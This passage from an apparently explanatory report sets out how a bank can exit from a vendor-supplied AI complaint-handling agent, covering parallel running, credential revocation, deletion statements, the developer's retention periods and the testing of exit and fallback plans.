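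At first, the old and new agents should receive the same complaints, but only the old one should be able to pay refunds, because otherwise customers might be refunded twice. A month of parallel running costs about €30,000 at €0.50 a case. If the agents disagree on 3% of complaints, employees will have to compare 60 cases a day, which is 12 hours of work. Once the differences are acceptable, the new agent can take over a small share of live cases and then the rest, with each complaint assigned to only one agent.

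**Revocation.** The bank should cancel the refund token, any token that can renew it, the old vendor's access to the gateway and the accounts its engineers used for support. It should also cancel test accounts, which may contain copies of real complaints. It should then try each credential, since one marked as cancelled may still work. For several months afterwards, any request under the old agent's identity should trigger an alarm.

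**Deletion.** As with routine deletions, the bank should check its own archive first. It can't inspect every disk at the vendor, so its proof of deletion will mostly be a signed statement that names the systems, the dates, the backups and anything the vendor has to keep by law. The bank can test part of that statement by trying to retrieve a deleted session, and its auditors can check the vendor's deletion process.

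A deletion statement that the vendor signs on the last day may be premature if the model developer still holds its 30-day safety copies. Whether the developer keeps these copies depends on the model. In Copilot, for example, Anthropic kept them for Fable 5 but not for its other models, according to GitHub (2026). For the later Fable 5.1, GitHub (2026) said certain enterprise customers could obtain zero retention. The bank therefore needs to know the rule for the exact model its vendor used, and should get a second statement once the retention period has passed. The same applies after an emergency switch to a fallback model, which may keep data that the original did not.

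The bank should be able to answer most later questions from customers and supervisors using its archive of audit trails. But it may need the vendor to explain an unfamiliar setting, so the vendor's duty to cooperate and the supervisor's right to information should continue after the contract ends. That duty may be of little use if the vendor goes bankrupt, which is another reason for the bank to copy the records while the service is running.

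### Testing whether the plan would work

The Basel Committee expects banks to test exit plans for practical matters such as budget, staff, technology and access to data. It also suggests that banks consider testing continuity plans jointly with critical providers. The bank can start with a discussion exercise based on the June withdrawal. In the exercise, someone calls the duty manager at 23:21 on a Friday to say that the model is no longer available. The manager has to find out which services use it, stop the agent from falling back automatically, and reach someone who can approve the cost of a replacement.

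Next, the bank should switch the agent off for four hours on an ordinary morning. The 15 trained people should settle 300 complaints in that time. If they settle only 180, each complaint is taking 20 minutes instead of 12, and losing the agent for 19 days would leave about 31,000 complaints waiting. The bank may also find that some employees' accounts have expired, or that some employees have never used the current refund rules.

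The fallback agent needs its own test. In a copy of the bank's systems, engineers can cut the connection just after a refund goes through and then switch providers. They should check that the payment records contain exactly one refund. In a separate test, they can give the exported files to someone who has never worked with the vendor and ask that person to get a working agent running.

Some findings show that the plan exists only on paper:

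| Finding | What would happen in a real exit |
|---|---|
| The "second provider" has not signed a contract | The bank would start months of checks during the interruption |
| The fallback uses the same developer's model | One order or outage could stop both |
| The plan assumes six months' notice in every case | Nobody would know what to do on the first night |
| The staff on the list have left or forgotten the work | The backlog would grow faster than planned |
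| Only the vendor's software can open the exported logs | The bank would lose its evidence with its access |
| A cancelled credential still works | The old vendor could still reach the bank's systems |
| Nobody can approve extra spending at the weekend | A replacement that is ready would sit unused |

The bank should fix each finding by a set date and repeat the test that revealed it. It should test at least once a year and after any change of model, vendor or key nth party. Reviewers should read the test cases as well as the final grade. Waghmare and Sufi found that their format for documenting a change of supplier would accept a record with no test cases, because such a record contains no failures.
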